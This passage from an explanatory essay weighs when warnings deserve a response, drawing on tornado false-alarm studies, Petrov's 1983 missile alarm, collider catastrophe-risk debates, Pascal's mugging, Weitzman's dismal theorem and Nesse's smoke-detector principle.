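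That study counted casualties but didn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), came closer by surveying 804 people within about a month of severe weather near their homes. The odds that a resident had taken some protective action were about 2% lower for each extra percentage point in the county's false-alarm ratio.

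The residents didn't seem to know how many of their warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though in most areas more than half the warnings were false. People in counties with more false alarms didn't report noticing more of them once the researchers allowed for other factors. They may have learned from their neighbours to ignore warnings, or the counties may have differed in some way that the survey missed. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result, and noted that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had not found that false alarms led people to ignore warnings.

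A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no such effect either. The local false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people said they had taken protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, and 38% said they would second-guess it.

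These answers came from paid online participants describing their own behaviour, and people may overestimate their patience with false alarms. The false-alarm ratio was also high almost everywhere, averaging about 87%, so the surveys show little about places with reliable warnings.

Experiments can vary the number of false alarms directly. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had 354 students play the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each night, a student could spend $1,000 of pretend money on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. A computer advised some students to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10%, and used a higher cutoff for others. The table shows how a student who always followed the advice would have done over the game's 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing.

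| Cutoff for advising salt | Times the computer advised salt | Share that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | **$55,000** |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

In one experiment, students decided whether to salt roads before nights when they might freeze, and faced a penalty if untreated roads froze. The best cutoff for a warning was a 20% chance of freezing, which is the cost of the salt divided by the penalty, and nearly two-thirds of the warnings at that cutoff were false. Students made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, and lowering it slightly made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more and made them more willing to follow the advice, perhaps because a 20% forecast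 doesn't look wrong when the night stays above freezing.

Studies of drivers also disagree. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had already had a false alarm moved over more slowly for an approaching emergency vehicle, but two false alarms did no more harm than one. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to heed collision warnings, and others in which false alarms made little difference.

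Overall, the evidence supports counting lost trust as part of the harm from a false alarm, but the size of that loss is uncertain and probably varies with the kind of warning. It could still be large enough to change the best cutoff. Moving from the medium cutoff to the loose one raises the detection rate from 80% to 95%, but if the extra false alarms reduced the share of people who respond by more than about 16%, the looser cutoff would protect fewer people.

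US tornado forecasters may already be close to the point where these effects cancel out. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance notice affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning and now miss more tornadoes, while their skill hasn't changed. Simmons told the newspaper there was merit in reducing false alarms, although his earlier result suggests that the extra misses would cancel much of the benefit.

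One harm of false alarms is that listeners lose trust, start dismissing all warnings, and then ignore a true one. This is a good reason for forecasters to issue fewer warnings, but a poor reason for listeners to dismiss them all. The harm comes from dismissing every warning, so anyone who cites it to defend that rule is admitting that the rule is dangerous.

### Responses that do harm

Another of Alexander's characters is a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin and wait. She misses two or three cases of cancer or something equally serious in her career, and Alexander thinks a rock could replace her. Mowshowitz calculates that she would see 160,000 patients in 40 years. If three died of cancers she missed, and one of those deaths was unavoidable, proper examinations would have saved one life per 80,000 patients.

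If each examination cost $100, saving a life would cost $8 million. That is less than the American figure of $12.5 million, but about three times the $2.7 million that Ardid and colleagues cite for New Zealand.

Mowshowitz also asks how many patients the doctor spared needless tests and treatment, and how many mostly harmless tumours she left alone. He doesn't estimate these numbers, but they could easily determine whether testing would do more good than harm. If tests wrongly found cancer in 1% of her patients, about 1,600 people would get needless treatment to save two. If that treatment killed more than one in 800 of them, testing would kill more people than it saved.

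However, the three missed cancers come from a story, and a real doctor would see many more in 160,000 visits. If her examinations could have prevented 30 deaths, the cost per life saved would fall to about $530,000. Mowshowitz also assumes that the doctor would send someone with a huge growth on his nose for tests, just as the guard gets up for a shout.

The response to a false alarm about swine flu in 1976 did harm. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. David Mathews, the US health secretary, wrote that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and injections began in October. Officials stopped them in December, after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause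 paralysis. Later studies put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people, or roughly 400 cases among the 40 million vaccinated.

The original decision is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was only 2%, and the campaign would have prevented a tenth of the million deaths. It would have saved 2,000 lives on average, which is a strong reason to vaccinate even if doing so causes about 400 cases of a disorder from which most patients recover. But by October the virus hadn't caused outbreaks anywhere else, so the danger was probably much smaller. If the chance had fallen to 1 in 10,000, the campaign would have saved only ten lives on average and still caused about 400 cases.

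Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. Officials could have made the vaccine in the spring, which would have cost money but harmed nobody, and then waited to see whether the virus spread before vaccinating anyone.

### When heeding the warning could be the catastrophe

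Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm, because he thought the Americans would start a war with far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

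Petrov couldn't launch missiles himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. But if they had retaliated, the false alarm would have started a nuclear war.

Following the dismissal rule would have led to the same answer Petrov gave, but he based his on the evidence. If the warning had shown hundreds of missiles, he might have reported it differently.

The action threshold needs a more general form for a case like this. Let *F* be the extra loss from heeding a false warning instead of dismissing it, and *M* the extra loss from dismissing a true warning instead of heeding it. Heeding then does less harm on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

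*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

When *F* is the cost of the response, *C*, and *M* is *L* − *C*, this gives the earlier threshold, *C* ÷ *L*. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Making both errors ten times worse doesn't change the threshold, because it depends only on the ratio between them.

For a commander deciding whether to retaliate, *F* is a nuclear war that would otherwise not have happened. *M* is only the harm that prompt retaliation would prevent, which may be small, since missiles already in flight will land anyway. If *M* is a tenth of *F*, he should retaliate only if he is at least 91% sure the attack is real. If retaliation would only add to the deaths, he shouldn't retaliate even if he is certain of the attack. A government may still want its enemies to believe it would retaliate, because the threat could deter an attack.

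Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even, well below 91%. The true chance may have been lower. If the chance of a real attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000, only about 1% of its alarms would be true.

Petrov's superiors had no safe choice. They might lose the chance to respond if they dismissed a true warning, or start the war if they heeded a false one. "Better safe than sorry" is advice to accept a small, certain loss to avoid a large, uncertain one, so it didn't help them when either error could be irreversible. They had to judge how likely the attack was and how much harm each error would do.

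The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to the precautionary principle in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). In its strong form, the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein pointed out that every option usually carries risks. Approving a new drug may harm patients, and so may withholding it from people who need it. Regulators who applied the principle consistently could do neither. Sunstein thought the principle seems to provide guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

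Sunstein's objection is to the claim that a possible catastrophe is enough to justify a response. It still allows comparing probabilities and losses, and Sunstein himself supported special precautions against some catastrophic risks. It doesn't justify dismissing every warning, because doing nothing may also cause serious harm. The swine flu campaign and the response to a missile alarm both had dangers of their own, but a queen who gets her boats ready puts hardly anyone at risk.

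### How rewards for alarm produce more alarms

If the queen of the volcanic island had punished her advisers for missed eruptions instead of false alarms, they would have warned her all the time. An adviser who wants to keep his post compares how much each error would harm him, not how much it would harm the island. If a false alarm does him no harm, it is in his interest to warn her however small the danger is.

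Doctors face some pressure to order unnecessary tests, because a patient is more likely to sue over a missed cancer than over an unneeded scan. Murphy observed in 1991 that weather forecasters tend to issue too many warnings because people regard a miss as more serious than a false alarm. Campaigners and journalists may also gain attention from a frightening claim long before anyone can check it.

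Warnings become weaker evidence as they become more common. When the honest advisers reported odd lava one year in ten, a report raised the chance of an eruption from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If they reported it nine years in ten, a report would raise the chance to only 1 in 900, so the queen would learn almost nothing from it.

False alarms can be likely even when nobody is rewarded for raising them, if many people are free to do so. Suppose 100 analysts independently study a harmless situation, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a threat. The chance that at least one will issue a warning is 63%. A listener who hears only from those who issue warnings should ask how many others studied the situation and found no threat.

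Some people who judge threats for a living may also be too ready to believe in them. Friedman analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Each official read 30 to 40 statements about world affairs and estimated the chance that each was true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time.

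Friedman also tested whether officials leaned towards saying yes. He asked some how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, another terrorist group, and asked others how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 pairs of questions like this, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% in 244 of them.

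Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, by which he means believing false statements, not issuing false warnings. The officials had nothing to gain from sounding alarmed, so the study doesn't show how rewards would affect their answers. Friedman suggests that people may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or may tend to say yes to whatever they are asked. Either tendency would lead people to overestimate the danger if asked "Will the volcano erupt?" but to underestimate it if asked "Will the volcano stay quiet?"

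Intelligence agencies often ask about threats, so the bias could still produce false alarms. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to make nuclear weapons, but the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman thinks focusing on the nuclear explanation may have made this mistake more likely, and he recommends estimating the chances of several explanations at once.

The survey recorded quick, intuitive answers, whereas real intelligence reports take much more work. Its results also give little support for dismissing warnings with great confidence. Statements that officials gave only a 10% chance of being true were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

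## Very large and unbounded losses

The action threshold falls as the possible loss grows, so a warning about the end of the world could deserve a response even at odds that people would ignore for a smaller loss. Physicists dealt with such a warning in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start a particle collider called RHIC. Some people feared that its collisions might produce a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert every atomic nucleus it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

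Two groups of physicists studied the danger instead of applying the dismissal rule. Both looked for evidence from similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and heavy nuclei also collide in open space. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would be gone and stars would explode more often than astronomers observe. From the observed rate of exploding stars, a panel from the European laboratory CERN calculated that the chance of destroying the Earth during RHIC's planned ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million. The panel called this "a safe and stringent upper bound".

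### 120 expected deaths

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120.

If the risk were as high as the bound, the expected death toll would therefore be 120. Brookhaven's panel gave several bounds, depending on how cautious its assumptions were, and at the weakest, 1 in 100,000, the expected toll would be 60,000. The leader of the CERN panel told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. Kent defended the calculation on the grounds that risk analysts normally treat a small chance of a huge loss as at least as bad as a certain loss equal to the average, which is why it can make sense to buy insurance. He thought RHIC would never have won political approval if it had been certain to kill 120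 people, so the bound alone couldn't justify running it.

He guessed that most people would tolerate fewer than about ten certain deaths for the sake of the experiment. Ten expected deaths correspond to a risk of 1 in 600 million, a twelfth of the CERN panel's bound.

Kent arrived at much lower figures by making comparisons with other policies. British guidelines for nuclear waste called for reducing risks until they were below 1 in a million a year, even for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. By the same standard, a risk of killing everyone would have to be below about 1 in 10^15 a year (10^15 is a million billion). Kent also thought that people not yet born should count. If Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, its destruction would mean the loss of 10^17 lives, and the acceptable risk would fall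 to 1 in 10^22 a year.

Some people involved in the decision preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts any man-made risk of extinction smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. He took the complaint that he had ignored the benefits of the research more seriously, since a discovery might save many lives. But he noted that the physicists had claimed the risk was negligible, and benefits could only make it worth taking.

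The figure of 120 deaths comes from an upper bound on the risk, so it is not a forecast. A risk above the bound would probably have left traces, and nobody has found any. The true risk could be anything below the bound, including zero. Kent used the bound as though it were the risk because a person with no other evidence should ask whether she would go ahead if the worst case were true.

Some of the bounds were also weaker than they looked. Brookhaven's panel used the Moon's survival to bound the risk, but the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving even if the risk had been as high as the panel's figures. By the 95% standard that gives 3 ÷ *n* for a run of failed warnings, those figures should be about three times as high.

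The physicists also had theoretical arguments. Killer strangelets would pose a risk only if strange matter were stable and could carry a negative charge, and if RHIC could make them. Most physicists found the arguments against these conditions convincing, and if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero. After Kent's criticism, Brookhaven's panel dropped its reassuring descriptions of the bounds and stressed that the theoretical arguments were compelling enough on their own. Kent thought this position might be defensible but set it aside, because he was asking only whether the bounds were enough.

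Theory and observation together could be much stronger than either alone. If someone is 99.9% sure on theoretical grounds that killer strangelets can't exist, and accepts the CERN panel's bound for the case where they can, the expected deaths fall from 120 to 0.12. But Kent warned that the two kinds of evidence aren't independent, because the physicists also needed theory to calculate the bounds.

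### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Price advised experts to ask how likely they are to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had already turned the same thought into a formula. A safety report gives the chance of disaster on the assumption that its argument is sound. If *r* is that chance, *q* is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and *s* is the chance of disaster if it does, then

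chance of disaster = (1 − *q*) × *r* + *q* × *s*.

Suppose a report puts the risk, *r*, at 1 in a billion, and *q* and *s* are each 1 in 1,000. The chance of disaster is then just over 1 in a million, a thousand times what the report claims. Making *r* even smaller would barely change this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the chance of such a disaster was below 1 in 10^40. With the same *q* and *s*, the chance of disaster would still be 1 in a million.

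Serious flaws in scientific work aren't rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The CERN panel's argument about strangelets needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument contains a mistake. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

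RHIC's safety case also had a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety and ignored the anthropic shadow. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected the argument, they still found a risk below 1 in a trillion a year. The episode suggests that *q* is far from negligible but that *s* may be small.

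The dispute is mostly about *s*, the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. *s* would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it "overly bold" to assume that without a substantive argument. A physicist could reply that a mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make it at all likely that a collider will destroy the Earth. If *s* is 1 in a billion, the expected loss is less than a thousandth of a death. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what *s* is.

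The best remedy is another argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. A 2008 study of the LHC gave three arguments. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, and the LHC's black holes would then be no more dangerous than those made by cosmic rays, which are harmless. If they can lose their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still see. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a billion. That still wouldn't meet Kent's standard of 1 in 10^15 without some reason to think disaster unlikely if all three failed.

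Nobody can prove that an activity is completely safe, so this reasoning might seem to forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do that than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel out. This answer fails if there is a particular reason to fear one choice more than the other, and anyone can invent such a reason.

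### When the loss has no limit

As the possible loss grows without limit, the action threshold approaches zero. Few claims are strictly impossible, so a person who minimises expected loss would have to heed almost every warning of an infinite loss, which is the opposite of what the dismissal rule prescribes.

No one can obey every warning of an infinite loss, because warnings can demand opposite responses. Suppose one prophet tells the queen of a volcanic island that everyone who leaves will suffer forever, and another says the same about everyone who stays. She thinks the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and the second a 1 in a billion chance. A thousandth of infinity and a billionth of infinity are both infinite, so the expected losses are the same and give her no reason to listen to the more believable prophet.

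She could ignore the multiplication and make eternal suffering as unlikely as possible, but then finite losses would stop mattering. If leaving raised the chance of eternal suffering by one in a trillion, she would have to stay, even if she were certain that the volcano was about to erupt. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a similar obsession with infinite gains. They imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on a search for infinite value, because they never become completely certain that it is impossible.

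### Pascal's mugging

Finite losses cause the same problem if there is no limit to how large they can be. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in his 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim gives him five dollars. She is almost sure he is lying, but if she puts the chance that he isn't at 1 in 10^30, he can threaten to kill 10^40 people, and her expected loss from refusing is ten billion lives.

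Yudkowsky argued that a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks, in reply to the objection that a bigger threat is less believable. On one common view of evidence, a hypothesis is less probable the longer it takes to describe. But a short description can specify a huge number. In one mathematical notation, two 3s with three arrows between them stand for a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Adding another arrow makes the number vastly larger while barely lengthening the description.

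Yudkowsky meant the story as an example of a mistake, not as advice to pay. Its name comes from Blaise Pascal, who argued in the 17th century that even a small chance of eternal happiness was worth any earthly sacrifice. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* retells the story as a dialogue in which the mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a promise of magic the next day. The mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

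A liar can exploit expected loss in this way because he can name as large a number as he likes. His victim could reply, as in the pencil example, that he is just as likely to kill all those people if she pays, but that answer works only if the two chances are exactly equal. If refusing makes the killings more likely by even 1 in 10^30, he can name a number large enough that the expected loss from refusing exceeds the loss from paying.

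### What each reply costs

Several replies would let the victim keep her money, but a paradox from Beckstead and Thomas helps explain why each has an unwelcome implication. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and slightly lowering the chance. Each trade looks good, so the man keeps accepting. After 50,000 trades he has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of living for 10^50,000 years, and he dies that night.

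The paradox also applies to losses. One certain death seems less bad than a 99.9% chance of ten deaths, which seems less bad than a 99.8% chance of 100, and so on. If every step makes things worse, the last prospect is worse than the first, and a person should accept a certain death to avoid a vast catastrophe that will almost certainly never happen. Beckstead and Thomas call this attitude reckless, and they call it timid to hold that at least one step does not make things worse. The only other option is to deny that a series of changes for the worse must end in something worse, which they find no more attractive.

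One timid reply is that there is a limit to how bad a loss can be. If the worst possible loss is a trillion times as bad as losing five dollars, the victim can ignore any threat less likely than 1 in a trillion. But once a loss is near the limit, further deaths hardly count. If ten billion deaths are near the limit, a 50% chance of killing ten trillion people is barely worse than a 50% chance of killing ten billion, and someone might accept the higher death toll to avoid a sprained ankle. Events that nobody can affect would also matter in strange ways. If enough people had already suffered in distant galaxies, saving everyone on Earth might make almost no difference.

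This reply also requires certainty that losses have a limit. A person may think they probably do but give some credence to a moral theory on which they don't. Beckstead and Thomas show that if she maximises expected utility under moral uncertainty, as many philosophers recommend, even the slightest credence in that theory can make her reckless.

The philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore probabilities below some cut-off, an idea he credits to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas object that an outcome's probability depends on how finely someone describes it. A pandemic with a 1 in 1,000 chance could happen in a million slightly different ways, each with a chance of about 1 in a billion. Someone with a cut-off of 1 in a million could then ignore every version of the pandemic, even though she ought to prepare for it.

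They suggest a better version, which ignores the most extreme outcomes if their combined probability is below the cut-off. But this treats chances on either side of the cut-off very differently. If the cut-off is 1 in 100,000, a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of human extinction matters less than a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a single death. A cut-off also does little to support the dismissal rule unless it is very high. To ignore every warning from a class in which one in 1,000 is true, a person would need a cut-off above 1 in 1,000. About 1 in 8,000 Americans dies on the roads each year, so the same cut-off would give her no reason to wear a seat belt.

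Another reply is that a claim becomes less probable as its stakes rise. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version of this in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, cited in the archived Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging*. He suggested that hardly anyone can decide the fate of a huge number of other people. If the lives of a billion people depend on one person's wallet, only about one person in a billion can be its owner. The victim should therefore start with at most a 1 in a billion chance that she is that person, so her expected loss stays at or below about one life, whatever number the mugger names.

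Someone who applies Hanson's penalty may have to reject good evidence. In 1983 a great many lives may have depended on Petrov's report, and he would have been wrong to conclude that he couldn't be so important. He had enough evidence of his position to overcome odds of a billion to one. But if 10^17 future lives are at stake, it is hard to imagine evidence that would be strong enough, so the penalty could rule out the largest catastrophes however good the case for them. The penalty also doesn't solve the devil's paradox, in which the chances are given and can't be revised.

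Finally, the victim could accept the conclusion and pay, but she would then have to pay any mugger who named large enough stakes. Beckstead and Thomas show that she would also have to give up one of two very basic principles of choice: that a gamble cannot be better than every prize it might yield, or that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

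These difficulties matter most at probabilities far below those of ordinary warnings. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people sometimes misapply the name to any case with high stakes. A warning with a 1 in 100 chance of being true isn't a mugging, even if billions of lives depend on it. Someone who wants to dismiss it needs a reason to think the chance is much lower.

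### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Honest forecasts can produce the same arithmetic as the mugger's threats. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called a "dismal theorem", with climate change as his main example. The theorem depends on how fast losses grow compared with how fast their chances shrink. In the table, each loss is ten times the one before, and the first has a 1% chance. The third and fifth columns show each loss multiplied by its chance.

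| Loss | Chance if it falls twentyfold each time | Expected loss | Chance if it falls fivefold each time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.005 | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.0025% | 0.0025 | 0.04% | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.000125% | 0.00125 | 0.008% | 0.08 |
| All losses, without end | | 0.02 | | unlimited |

The expected loss is finite when the chance of a loss falls faster than its size grows, because worse cases then add less and less to the total. If the chance falls more slowly, each worse case adds more than the last and the expected loss has no limit. A distribution has a "fat tail" when the chance of an outcome falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

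Weitzman argued that climate change could involve both a fat tail of extreme outcomes and losses without limit. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and the data are limited. Accounting for that uncertainty makes the tail fatter. In a standard economic formula, losing a dollar hurts someone more the poorer she is, with no limit as her consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions make the expected harm infinite and imply that society should give up almost everything it has now to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman didn't recommend that, but he thought it showed that a cost-benefit analysis could depend almost entirely on how the analyst treated the worst cases. Capping the loss gives a finite answer, but that answer depends on the cap.

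William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, accepted the mathematics but doubted that the conditions often hold. If losses grew without limit as consumption approached zero, people would pay almost anything to avoid a minuscule chance of zero consumption, yet they run small risks of death every day for convenience. Many reasonable distributions also don't have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply. And people can learn as they go, so they may be able to change course before the worst happens.

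Nordhaus's point about consumption amounts to limiting how bad a loss can be, so it has the same drawback as the first reply to the mugger. Even with a limit, the worst cases can matter a great deal. If the largest possible loss in the table is 1,000, the slowly falling chances give a total of 0.15, more than half of it from the bottom row.

### Catastrophe at ordinary prices

The case against dismissing every warning can be made without assuming unlimited losses. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make it using the methods US agencies use for road safety, and cite a 2004 book by the judge Richard Posner as a precedent. Agencies start from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. Economists call this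 the value of a statistical life, and $7 million is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses.

Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including better protective equipment, vaccine research and work on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and assume it would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and they take the world population to be at most nine billion. Each American's chance of dying would therefore fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.

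The table shows what this is worth, and how large the reduction in risk would have to be to justify spending $400 billion.

| What counts | Value of a 0.1-point reduction | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| All the American lives saved, without discounting | $1.27 trillion | 0.03 points |
| The same lives, discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion | 0.06 points |
| Only the benefit to Americans alive today, also discounted | $517 billion | 0.08 points |

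The package passes in every row, even though the table leaves out deaths in other countries and everyone who would never be born. With the undiscounted figure, an American would pay about $1,200 for a reduction in risk worth about $3,850 to her.

The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to defend it in full, and ask readers to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like this one. If the figure were only one in 2,000, the package's discounted value would fall to $323 billion, less than its cost. They start from Toby Ord's estimates, which imply about a 1.85% chance of such a catastrophe in a decade. A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.05% would have to reject the package even if it eliminated the risk, though she could still favour its cheaper parts.

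One part of Shulman and Thornley's argument depends much less on disputed forecasts, because it assumes only a repeat of a disaster that has already happened. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. If the yearly chance is 1%, reducing it to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost.

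Counting future people can greatly increase the estimated loss, depending on the discount rate. If the population stays constant and every year of life counts equally, a billion future years count a billion times as much as one. If each year counts 3% less than the year before, all future years together count for about 33 present ones, and at 7% for about 14. Discounting therefore limits the loss even if humanity would have lasted forever.

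Discounting makes distant deaths count for almost nothing. At 3% a year, one death today matters as much as 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. Kent saw no good reason to value an unknown person alive today above an unknown person in the future, and the British radiation guidelines he cited gave future people at least as much protection as people now. Without discounting, his 10^17 future lives would multiply the value of preventing extinction about ten million times. Shulman and Thornley object that a government that reasoned this way would have to impose extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters wouldn't accept it.

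The risk of extinction can be a reason to discount future benefits, since there may be nobody left to enjoy them. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, model people who face both their own deaths and the end of the species. Having children can at least partly make up for individual deaths, but not for extinction, so the yearly chance of extinction always adds to the discount rate. If that chance is 1%, a benefit due in 50 years is worth about 60% of what it would otherwise be. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people have less reason to invest in avoiding extinction when the threat is greater.

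That is a good reason not to wait 50 years for a benefit, but a poor reason to neglect a danger that people can reduce now. Halving next year's risk of extinction prevents ten times as much expected loss when the risk is 1% as when it is 0.1%. If the risk stayed high afterwards, surviving the year would be worth less, but the people alive now would still have that year to live.

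## What evolution and repeated exposure favour

Birds at a garden feeder fly off at the slightest movement, though hardly any of these movements comes from a hawk. A bird that ignored them all would be right nearly every time, and would eat more until a hawk caught it. Animals have faced the choice between fleeing and ignoring possible threats for hundreds of millions of years, so their behaviour is some evidence about which rules survive natural selection.

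### The smoke-detector principle

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, imagines an animal that hears a noise and has to decide whether to run. Running uses 100 calories, and an animal attacked by a lion loses the equivalent of 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. If the animal runs from 100 noises that each have a 2% chance of being a lion, 98 will be false alarms, but running will use 10,000 calories in total and save 20,000.

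The name comes from household smoke detectors, which go off for burnt toast because a detector that never did so might also miss a fire. Nesse thinks pain, vomiting, coughing and anxiety work the same way, and that a panic attack is often a flight response when there is no danger.

Nesse's claim that a 1% threshold makes 99% of responses false alarms is true only for noises exactly at the threshold. The animal also runs from louder noises, which are more likely to be a lion. If 90 noises in 100 had a 1% chance of being a lion and the other ten had a 50% chance, about 94% of its flights would be false alarms. Nesse was more careful in the earlier *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*. In that example, an attack harmed the animal 1,000 times as much as fleeing did, and he limited the figure of 999 false alarms in 1,000 to flights "at this response threshold".

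Doctors often block these alarms with medicines for pain, fever and coughs, and a defender of the dismissal rule could cite this in the rule's favour. The medicines usually do little harm, as one would expect if most of the responses were unnecessary. But a patient who can't cough after surgery may get pneumonia. Nesse added in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that blocking a response helps only if someone can anticipate when it will be essential to prevent a catastrophe. A doctor can check for recent surgery before suppressing a cough, but someone who follows the dismissal rule makes no such check.

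Some animals do the equivalent of checking for danger. Young water fleas grow sharp protective helmets only if the water contains chemicals that predators release when they digest other water fleas. Growing a helmet every time would waste energy, but never growing one would be fatal in a pond with predators.

### Error management theory

In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) extended this reasoning to human judgment. They argued that wherever one kind of error was regularly worse for our ancestors than the other, natural selection would favour a bias towards the less harmful error, even if people then made more errors overall.

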